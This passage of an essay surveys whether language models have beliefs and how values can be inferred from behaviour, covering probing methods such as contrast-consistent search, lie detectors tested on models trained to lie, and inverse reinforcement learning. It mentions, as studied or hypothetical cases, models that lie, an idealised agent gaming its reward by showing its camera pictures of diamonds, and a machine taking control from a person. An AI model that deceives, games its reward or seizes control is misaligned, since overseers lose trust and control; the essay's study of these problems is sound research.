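I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

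Suppose that two activations are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and that a statement is true exactly when they match. A linear probe can do no better than give every statement a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A probe that can multiply the two activations is always right, so the usable information for such probes is one bit. If the model's next layer does the multiplication, a linear probe on that layer also gets one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example, since plain text is far easier to learn from than encrypted text.

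On this account, the claim that "the activations contain the truth value" is incomplete until someone specifies which decoders can extract it. For questions about what the model believes, it would be reasonable to choose decoders about as powerful as the model's own later layers. But those layers might not use information they could easily decode, and it would be odd to call that unused information the model's belief.

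### Looking for truth without labels

Training a probe on labelled statements also limits it to questions people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
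2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the difference between the two words themselves.
4. Train a probe that gives the first version a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻, so as to minimise the average of two penalties added together:

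consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, but the confidence penalty would then be 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the total is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Neither penalty uses the right answer or determines which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe under whichever reading was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

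On ten sets of questions, averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, tended to continue the pattern, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to have found knowledge in the model even when the model's answers were wrong. Burns and colleagues argued that this was possible because few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in the required way.

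### Why any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in that way. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

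confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. This probe does as well as any probe can, and it sorts the questions by h.

The proof works because both penalties compare two answers to the same question, so a classifier can mark either answer as true without affecting its penalty on any other question. For ten questions, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classifiers therefore incur no penalty, and only one of them is right about all ten.

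A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any trained probe and any choice of questions, we can replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency penalty is 0.01 both times. The confidence penalty also stays the same once it treats values near 1 like values near 0. Farquhar and colleagues made this correction because the original penalty favoured low probabilities. So any probe can be turned into any other classifier without changing either penalty, much as Putnam could permute what words refer to without changing which sentences are true.

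The theorems show that if CCS finds truth, the penalties are not the reason. They do not show that training will produce an arbitrary classifier, and a linear probe may be unable to express most such classifiers. What CCS finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features that would stand out. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

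The researchers first added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%) for CCS and two other methods that use no labels. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time. The researchers then replaced the added words with a sentence in which a character, Alice, called the review positive or negative, also at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone.

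In a third test, the model saw examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given, though they stayed fairly accurate on other topics.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The distractions had less effect on an instruction-tuned version of another model, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to mislead the probes. They also admit that the probe in the second test may not represent Alice's opinion at all, because it may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one she used.

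Consistency seems to have contributed little even when CCS worked. A standard method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries a different normalisation, but acknowledges that the most prominent feature left after the usual subtraction may not be knowledge.

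### Probes and the word "not"

Training probes on labelled statements does not solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on such statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The rebuilt probes read the activations of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Like the originals, they did well on subjects that were not in their training data, but their accuracy fell when the statements contained "not". The table gives their accuracy in the fourth-to-last layer.

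| Test | Scientific facts (%) | Companies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| Negated statements, after training on ordinary statements about other subjects | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Negated statements, after training on all the ordinary statements and on negated ones about the other subject in this table | 56.8 | 62.9 |

On scientific facts, the probe classified 82.1% of the original statements correctly, but only 37.3% of the negated ones. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated statement right only when it got the original wrong, which would be about 18% of the time. The actual 37.3% is closer to that than to 82.1%.

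CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57% on pairs made of a statement and its negation, even though its penalties were close to zero. In the same layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for ordinary statements and 0.012 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. It had learned to detect negation, which the subtraction step was supposed to prevent.

Adding negated sentences to the training data would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a more basic problem. Researchers can label only statements that people agree on, and among those, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners". Testing for coherence cannot separate these properties, because for any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is 1. A probe for "true and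 commonly believed" therefore passes the CCS coherence test.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not detect a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and forecasting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own predictions.

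### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each comes in degrees.

- *Accuracy*: the state, as decoded, is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. This plays the part of the principle of charity.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
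- *Uniformity*: the same decoding works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Azaria and Mitchell's probes relied on accuracy alone and CCS mainly on coherence, and both failed on negations. If models represented truth uniformly across subjects, researchers could decode beliefs about questions they cannot answer themselves. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction for plain statements about cities could differ from the one for negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity partly as a matter of what is useful to the interpreter. A model might store the truth of complicated sentences in later layers than that of simple ones, and a decoder that read the right layers would still count as uniform. A sceptic may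 reply that a decoder which needs a long list of locations is itself supplying some of the structure attributed to the model.

### What changing the activations can show

Researchers can check accuracy, coherence and uniformity by reading activations and comparing the results, but to check use they have to change the activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. If such shifts systematically make the model do worse, that is evidence the model was using the direction.

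The direction might, however, control only the choice between those two words. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which the model advises a person who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the altered state has served as a premise in the choice of what to take, which is much closer to what beliefs do. The test could also check uniformity more strictly, by using a direction found with sentences about cities to change advice about umbrellas. A shift of equal size in a random direction would be a control, since a large shift may change the model's answers just by damaging it.

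No intervention can completely test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, because what a belief leads to depends on everything else in the system. An honest speaker and a liar both need to know where the money is, but they say different things about it. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of changing a belief as exactly as they can predict the effect of changing a grammatical feature. If they edit the activation for "people" from plural to singular, for example, the next word should change from "are" to "is".

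*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes can predict which of a model's internal states will help it solve a task. The researchers took states from the model's written-out reasoning and transplanted them into runs without the reasoning, where some led to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising where a state came from. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the result. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but a state that helps with a task need not be a belief.

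Lie detectors are a harder test, because they have to separate what a model believes from what it writes. According to *Did you lie*, a report on the forum LessWrong, several kinds of detector work better on more capable models when a prompt tells the model to lie. But when the researchers trained 13 models to lie, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. The internal state that accompanies lying on request may therefore differ from the one that accompanies lying in general. Such tests are also hard to set up, because researchers must already know what a model believes in order to score a detector's answers. They found that this is unclear for most existing models trained to lie. For their own models, they relied on what the models wrote while reasoning, which also has to be interpreted.

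Another difficulty is that a model's representations may be less stable than a person's beliefs, which mostly stay the same from one minute to the next unless the person learns something. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a paper from February 2026, reports such changes. If a truth direction changed this way, the model's beliefs might have changed, or the direction might no longer represent what it did when the researchers trained the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be.

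### From concepts to attitudes

So far the probes have tested only for a mark of truth. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks researchers should aim for a full account of a system's *propositional attitudes*, meaning its beliefs, desires, intentions and other attitudes towards propositions such as "it is hot outside". He calls this *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

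Much work on neural networks looks for concepts, but Chalmers argues that concepts alone don't show what a system believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from background attitudes, which it would hold in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a background attitude. A probe on activations may miss a background belief until something in the text activates it.

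Chalmers presents the project as a version of Lewis's problem about Karl. Researchers have most of the physical facts about a language model that Lewis could only imagine having about Karl. To avoid arguing over whether the model has a mind, Chalmers allows *generalized* attitudes, which don't require one. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. This makes the project easier to begin but its success less informative, because almost everyone who doubts that language models have beliefs means more by "belief" than a state a thermostat can have.

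### The case against and the case for

The best-known argument that language models lack beliefs starts from what they learn to do. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together forms of words it has seen without reference to their meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model only predicts which words follow which. It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is a figure of speech. In his view, something can be said to have beliefs in the full sense only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which such a model cannot do as people do.

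Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the goal of a process with the means of achieving it. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and some animals came to track the truth because this helped them reproduce. Predicting text could likewise favour a model that keeps track of what is true. Some evidence suggests that this happens with simpler facts. Researchers have decoded the position of the pieces on a board from the activations of a network trained on the game Othello, and have found signs that language models represent colours and directions. Goldstein and Levinstein also examine the parrot argument, the claim that models cannot understand prompts about the outside world, and the claim that memorised text and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do. They conclude that none of these challenges succeeds.

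The reply defeats the argument that training on prediction rules out belief, but it does not show that any particular model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann say that this is largely a question for experiments. The best evidence for sceptics is now that probes meant to detect truth have instead picked up negation, random words and a character's opinion. However, labelled probes often work on new subjects, and changing activations along a supposed truth direction can change a model's answers, which is the best evidence for belief. These findings make it likely that some models have internal states that carry information about truth and affect what the models write. They fall well short of showing that a model relies on a single set of beliefs across all subjects.

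Farquhar and colleagues suggest why such a set may be hard to find even if it exists. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help any system predict text from the internet. Each of those sets of beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own, and most will be just as accurate on uncontroversial questions. A novelist also keeps track of what every character believes, but we can tell which beliefs are the novelist's by watching which ones guide the novelist's own life. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models did too little for this kind of evidence to help much. Models that use tools to carry out long tasks now do much more, and a model that acts on the same beliefs whichever character it is writing for would be a good candidate for having them. But to recognise that pattern, an observer also needs some idea of what the model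 is trying to achieve.

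## What a person's behaviour shows about their values

In the shortest possible game of chess, White moves two pawns and Black gives checkmate on the second move. White may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played perfectly, since no other moves lose faster.

Nearly everyone would choose the first explanation, because most chess players want to win. That is knowledge about other players, which the record of White's moves does not contain. An observer who sees only a person's behaviour must infer what the person believes, what they want, and how well they act on both.

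### Belief and value in a single bet

Economists often measure beliefs through bets. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains presumably thinks rain is about 30% likely. This inference assumes that a euro is worth as much to them in the rain as in the sun. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a case where such an assumption fails. An illness has paralysed a man, and his wife does not know whether he will recover within a year. She would enjoy extra money more if he recovered and they could spend it together.

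Suppose she thinks recovery is as likely as not, and values an extra euro at 4 units if he recovers and 2 if he does not. For small sums, a bet that pays her x euros if he recovers and costs her y euros if he does not is worth

0.5 × 4x − 0.5 × 2y = 2x − y.

Another woman in the same position gives recovery a probability of 0.8. She values a euro at 2.5 units if her husband recovers and 5 if he does not, perhaps because she would have to pay for his care. To her the bet is worth

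0.8 × 2.5x − 0.2 × 5y = 2x − y.

The two women accept and refuse exactly the same bets. An economist who assumed that a euro was worth the same to them whether or not the husband recovered would conclude that both gave recovery a probability of two-thirds, but neither did. As with reflectance and illumination, the evidence determines only the products, in this case the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of a euro in that outcome. Any probability q between 0 and 1 fits the bets if a euro is worth 2/q units when the husband recovers and 1/(1 − q) units when he does not. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of Tsakas's paper, states the general rule.

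The mathematician Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage discussed a similar example in their letters. Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, agreed that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Many economists still live with it. As *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out, the rival pairs of beliefs and utilities predict the same bets. The difference matters to someone who wants to know the belief itself, such as an investor who asks an expert where house prices are going.

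Tsakas proposes asking the wife to bet on something she has no stake in. Suppose her husband joins a trial that gives him an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. She bets on which one he received, first on the supposition that he recovers and then on the supposition that he does not. Once his health is settled, she does not care which he took, so a euro is worth the same to her either way. Let μ be the probability she gives to recovery with the placebo, and ν the probability with the drug. If her bets show that she would give the placebo 20% if he recovered and 60% if he did not, then

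μ/(μ + ν) = 0.2 and (1 − μ)/(2 − μ − ν) = 0.6.

The only solution is μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.4. Since the placebo does nothing, she must have thought all along that he had a 10% chance of recovering.

This method also assumes that she does not care which treatment he received, which the experimenter cannot test from her bets. This assumption is much easier to defend than the usual one, because the experimenter can look for a treatment, or some other fact, that she has no reason to care about.

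### Rewards that fit a rational person

Now suppose the observer knows what the person believes. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, use a person's behaviour over time to infer a *reward function*, which scores what the person does in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that economists independently developed very similar mathematics. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximise their expected total reward, where the value of a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step into the future.

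The assumption has worked well in practice. Google inferred travellers' preferences about distance, traffic, hills and scenery from 110 million trips, and used them to improve its route recommendations by 16–24% on its measure of quality. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists there could not observe what buyers would do under a lower tax. They inferred buyers' preferences instead, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

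Yet even perfectly rational behaviour fits many reward functions. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long series of moves, the number for each later situation enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person started, so the change cannot affect any choice. It is like paying a commuter a bonus for reaching a café and taking it back, with interest, when they leave. Researchers call such a change *potential shaping*.

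*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that, if rewards may depend on both the situation and the action, this ambiguity remains however much data the observer collects. If rewards depend on the situation alone, behaviour can determine them up to a constant, but only where different actions change the future in sufficiently varied ways. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same limit applies when situations and actions vary continuously. A researcher who needs a single answer can add a condition that selects one reward function from the set, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does, but the selection is a convention and doesn't reveal anything more about the person.

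Behaviour can show less about a person's values in games with several players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that one observed pair of strategies may not be enough to determine a player's exact reward function. It aims instead to find a reward function that would lead to roughly the same strategic behaviour.

The ambiguity from potential shaping does little harm as long as actions keep the same consequences, because the candidate reward functions then rank all courses of action in the same order. The ambiguity is much worse if the person may not be rational.

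### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is the person's policy, π, or what they would do in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if

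p(R) = π.

They suppose that the observer already knows the person's entire policy. Such an observer can predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn by watching. The observer still has to work out how to divide the policy into a planner and a reward.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, by definition. Behaviour by itself therefore rules out no reward function. White may have wanted to win, to lose, or to keep both bishops, and made the same moves in each case.

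This matters to anyone, or any machine, that tries to help. *Regret* is how much reward a course of action loses compared with the best one available:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the expected total reward from following π, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could obtain. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. A simple case shows why. Suppose that under R the worst policy scores 0, the best scores 10, and the helper's policy scores v. The helper's regret is 10 − v if the person wants R, and v if the person wants the opposite, −R. One of these is at least 5.

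Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. A reviewer for the 2018 NeurIPS conference saw little new in the bound and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

### Why a simplicity prior does not help

Results that hold when all hypotheses have equal weight often fail when simpler hypotheses get more weight. The planner in the proof seems to be a trivial interpretation, because it contains the person's entire behaviour. One might expect "wants to win but plays badly" to be a much shorter description.

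Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, and point to three compatible pairs that they call degenerate.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows π, whatever the reward |
| 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

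The first row describes a person who acts without any desires. The second describes a person who wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds. The last describes a person who hates all of their own actions and always chooses the one they hate most.

All three are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. Take the simplest compatible pair. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function, which gives π, and another short program can turn π into any row of the table. If these steps take at most c bits, then

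K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c.

A further pair reverses what the person wants. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Behaviour that fits a person who wants health and friendship and pursues them fairly sensibly also fits a person who wants sickness and loneliness and just as consistently acts against those wants. Preferring the simpler explanation hardly helps to choose between the two, because a program that searches for the smallest number needs no more code than one that searches for the largest.

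Other measures of simplicity do not do much better. Limiting the planner's complexity still allows the pairs in the last two rows of the table, and limiting the reward function's complexity allows the pair in the first. Taking running time into account does not exclude a planner that just follows π, since it runs as fast as the behaviour it describes. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not exclude degenerate solutions either, because one degenerate pair can cover half of all situations and another the rest.

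These results depend on the constant c, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a language could be rigged to describe the intended pair in one symbol. They call a language reasonable if c is small in it, but don't say how small, and the same reviewer complained about this in their draft. It is a real weakness, because under a simplicity prior 20 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million. The theorems establish that simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs, but not that it prefers them to the pair most people would accept.

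### The unproved step

That would require the acceptable pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three informal arguments.

They first argue that an acceptable pair must contain much detail about human error. In one experiment, people thought of the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected what they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. An acceptable pair must specify how strong this bias is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the person in them makes either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step.

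They also argue that this detail does not follow from behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently, people disagree about which choices in a famous puzzle about gambling are rational, and some change their minds when they hear the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one. The NeurIPS reviewer at first thought the assumption behind the conjecture was strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing.

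### Whether the argument would also defeat physics

One critic objects that this reasoning would also show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. The same history also follows from empty initial conditions and a single law that this exact history happens, or from initial conditions that contain the whole history and laws that do nothing. Both pairs are nearly as simple as possible, for the same reason as before. The true laws are also complicated, they imply facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, and physicists have not finished finding them.

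The critic also finds a gap in the argument. A degenerate pair has to include a description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest description may be "apply this planner to this reward function", with the intended planner and reward filled in. The degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair plus some extra material, so a search through all possible pairs from shortest to longest would find the intended one first. The complexity of human biases does not count against this, since the question is whether the intended pair is more complex than the simplest program that produces the behaviour.

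Defenders of the conjecture compare the problem to compressed files. If one file expands into a picture, and another expands into the same picture plus an unrelated one, the second file must be longer. An acceptable pair produces both the behaviour and a full account of the person's biases, according to which anchoring is a mistake but paying more for chocolate that tastes better is not. So, they argue, it must be longer than a pair that produces only the behaviour. The critic replies that this assumes the behaviour and the biases are unrelated, as the two pictures are. If the intended pair is the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the account of biases adds no length. The defenders accept that this is possible, but point out that nobody has found a simple way to get from the behaviour to the biases.

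They also deny that the two cases are alike. Physicists see the same laws operate under many conditions, and can set up new ones in a laboratory. An observer of a person sees only what one planner does with one reward function, and never sees the reward function itself. This seems to be the most important difference. Psychologists can try to reduce this difference by paying people to do well at a task, but then they have to assume that the people want the money.

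Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, and change the rest of their theory to match, without altering any prediction or causing harm. Reversing a person's planner and reward also leaves every prediction the same, but a helper who acted on the reversed reward would work against the person. The critic's hypothesis does not solve this problem, because even if the intended pair of planner and reward were the simplest, its reversal would be almost as simple.

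The critic has shown that the conjecture is unproved and the arguments for it are weaker than they look. This doesn't show that simplicity is enough, and the critic suspects it isn't. The simplest account of what a brain does may have many parts, none of which is plainly a planner or a reward. People would then have to argue about which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

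Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. The commonest is that people usually choose what is best for them and otherwise err at random. In the standard version, the probability of an action a in situation s is

p(a) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, and β, which must be positive, measures how reliably they choose well. This excludes the reversed pair, since someone who always did worst by their own standards would need a negative β.

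The inference goes wrong when errors are systematic. Suppose someone sets an alarm every night for a morning run, and four days out of five turns it off and goes back to sleep. From these odds of 4 to 1, an observer would infer that staying in bed is better by ln 4/β, or about 0.7 if β is 2. If the person really values the run but is weak-willed in the morning, the observer has the preference backwards, and will grow more confident in it as the weeks go by.

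Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far the assumed planner can differ from the true one before the inferred reward is wrong. By one of their definitions, the inferred reward is right if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Some errors about the planner are therefore harmless. For example, an observer who thinks that β is 4 when it is 2 will infer reward differences half as large as the real ones, but will still rank all policies correctly.

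Other errors matter even when they are small. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they give the same ranking. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

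Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.98. Under the observer's assumption, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward does not change behaviour, so the observer cannot tell whether to include it. For someone whose discount factor is 0.98, the added terms no longer cancel, leaving an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else, the person appears to gain 10 points for every step that ends in the kitchen, which may outweigh everything they care about. The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

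Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A person who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee may choose tea 50.1% of the time, and a few unusual days would reverse the inferred preference. The example also shows a limit of the result, because the measure of distance does not reflect how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, and getting this preference wrong would matter very little to the person.

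All these theorems concern what an observer can guarantee in the worst case. An observer who thought it absurd that anyone would value kitchens so highly would do better, but only by using a prior about what people value. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions, and warn that this helps only if the set still contains the true one.

### Known biases and people's own judgements

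Researchers can also build particular biases into the planner. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues included short-sighted planning and a form of discounting under which a person prefers in the evening to run the next morning, but would rather stay in bed when morning comes. Their method estimates the bias and the preferences together. It would describe the runner better, but someone still has to decide that the evening preference is the real one. The person may set the alarm out of guilt, and know in the morning that they would rather sleep.

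*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a similar assumption in robotics. A person who demonstrates a task may neglect some feature of it because they do not care about it or because they are not paying attention. The paper therefore describes a method in which the robot asks for further demonstrations that attend to the neglected features. The method models the two sets of demonstrations with different levels of rationality but the same reward function. This is sensible if the request changes only people's attention. If it also suggests to them that the feature ought to matter, the robot will wrongly treat the effect of that suggestion as a preference they already had.

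How we divide a person into a planner and a reward also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a drug makes someone spend all their money on lottery tickets. On one interpretation, the person is as rational as before but now wants lottery tickets. On another, their values are the same and the drug makes them act against those values. Both interpretations fit the person's behaviour before and after the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine that perfectly served an irrational person's values might have reason to take control from that person, unless it counted making one's own decisions among those values.

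People often agree when they judge one another's values and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. A machine could try to learn these assumptions from what people say, much as a radical interpreter starts from the principle of charity. But speech is also behaviour. Someone who says "I ought to be exercising instead of watching television" may be sincerely reporting that their behaviour does not match their values, or may want to seem disciplined, and an observer has to decide which before the remark can count as evidence about values.

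People's answers about their values can also depend on things as minor as the order of the questions. Shared judgements rule out the degenerate pairs, because nobody believes that a friend wants nothing. They help much less in the runner's case, where sensible people disagree.

The same difficulty arises with language models. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the same year Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express can change when researchers present the questions slightly differently. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes will appear to prefer the one it picks, even if it has no preference. A utility function that fits the answers well is therefore good evidence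 of a preference only if it also predicts how the model answers questions in other forms and what it does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

### Looking inside the brain

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish between values that fit their behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is very unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

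Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If we looked inside her head and found that she calculated the odds from the cards and called because her chance of winning was above a half, she would seem to want the money. If we found instead that she judged Bob's manner and called because her chance was *below* a half, she would seem to want to flatter Bob.

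This could distinguish a reward function from its reversal, which no simplicity prior can do. But Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a program whose variables have names such as "cards" and "win", and a brain has no such labels. Someone must first establish that a certain pattern of activity represents Alice's chance of winning and not her chance of losing. Researchers who look for beliefs in language models have the same problem. Brain evidence also would not settle the runner's case, because finding one process that sets the alarm and another that turns it off does not show which of them reflects what the runner values.

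### When values concern things that physics does not mention

So far we have assumed a list of situations that a reward function can score. But people value things such as friends and health, which do not appear in a list of particles. A reward function therefore also needs an interpretation map, which may have to change when the person, or a machine that serves them, learns more about the world.

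Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, illustrates this with a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems exact, since diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. The article starts with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that might predict its sensory data. One of these programs may contain a perfect model of the world, but nobody knows which parts of it represent diamonds. The designers could reward the agent for seeing diamonds, but it could then earn the reward by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

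Suppose the designers therefore let the agent consider only hypotheses in which the world consists of simple, indivisible atoms, and have it measure diamond by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The real world obeys quantum mechanics, so the agent's best remaining explanation is that it lives inside an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum mechanics. It will then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the computer and ignore the carbon around it.

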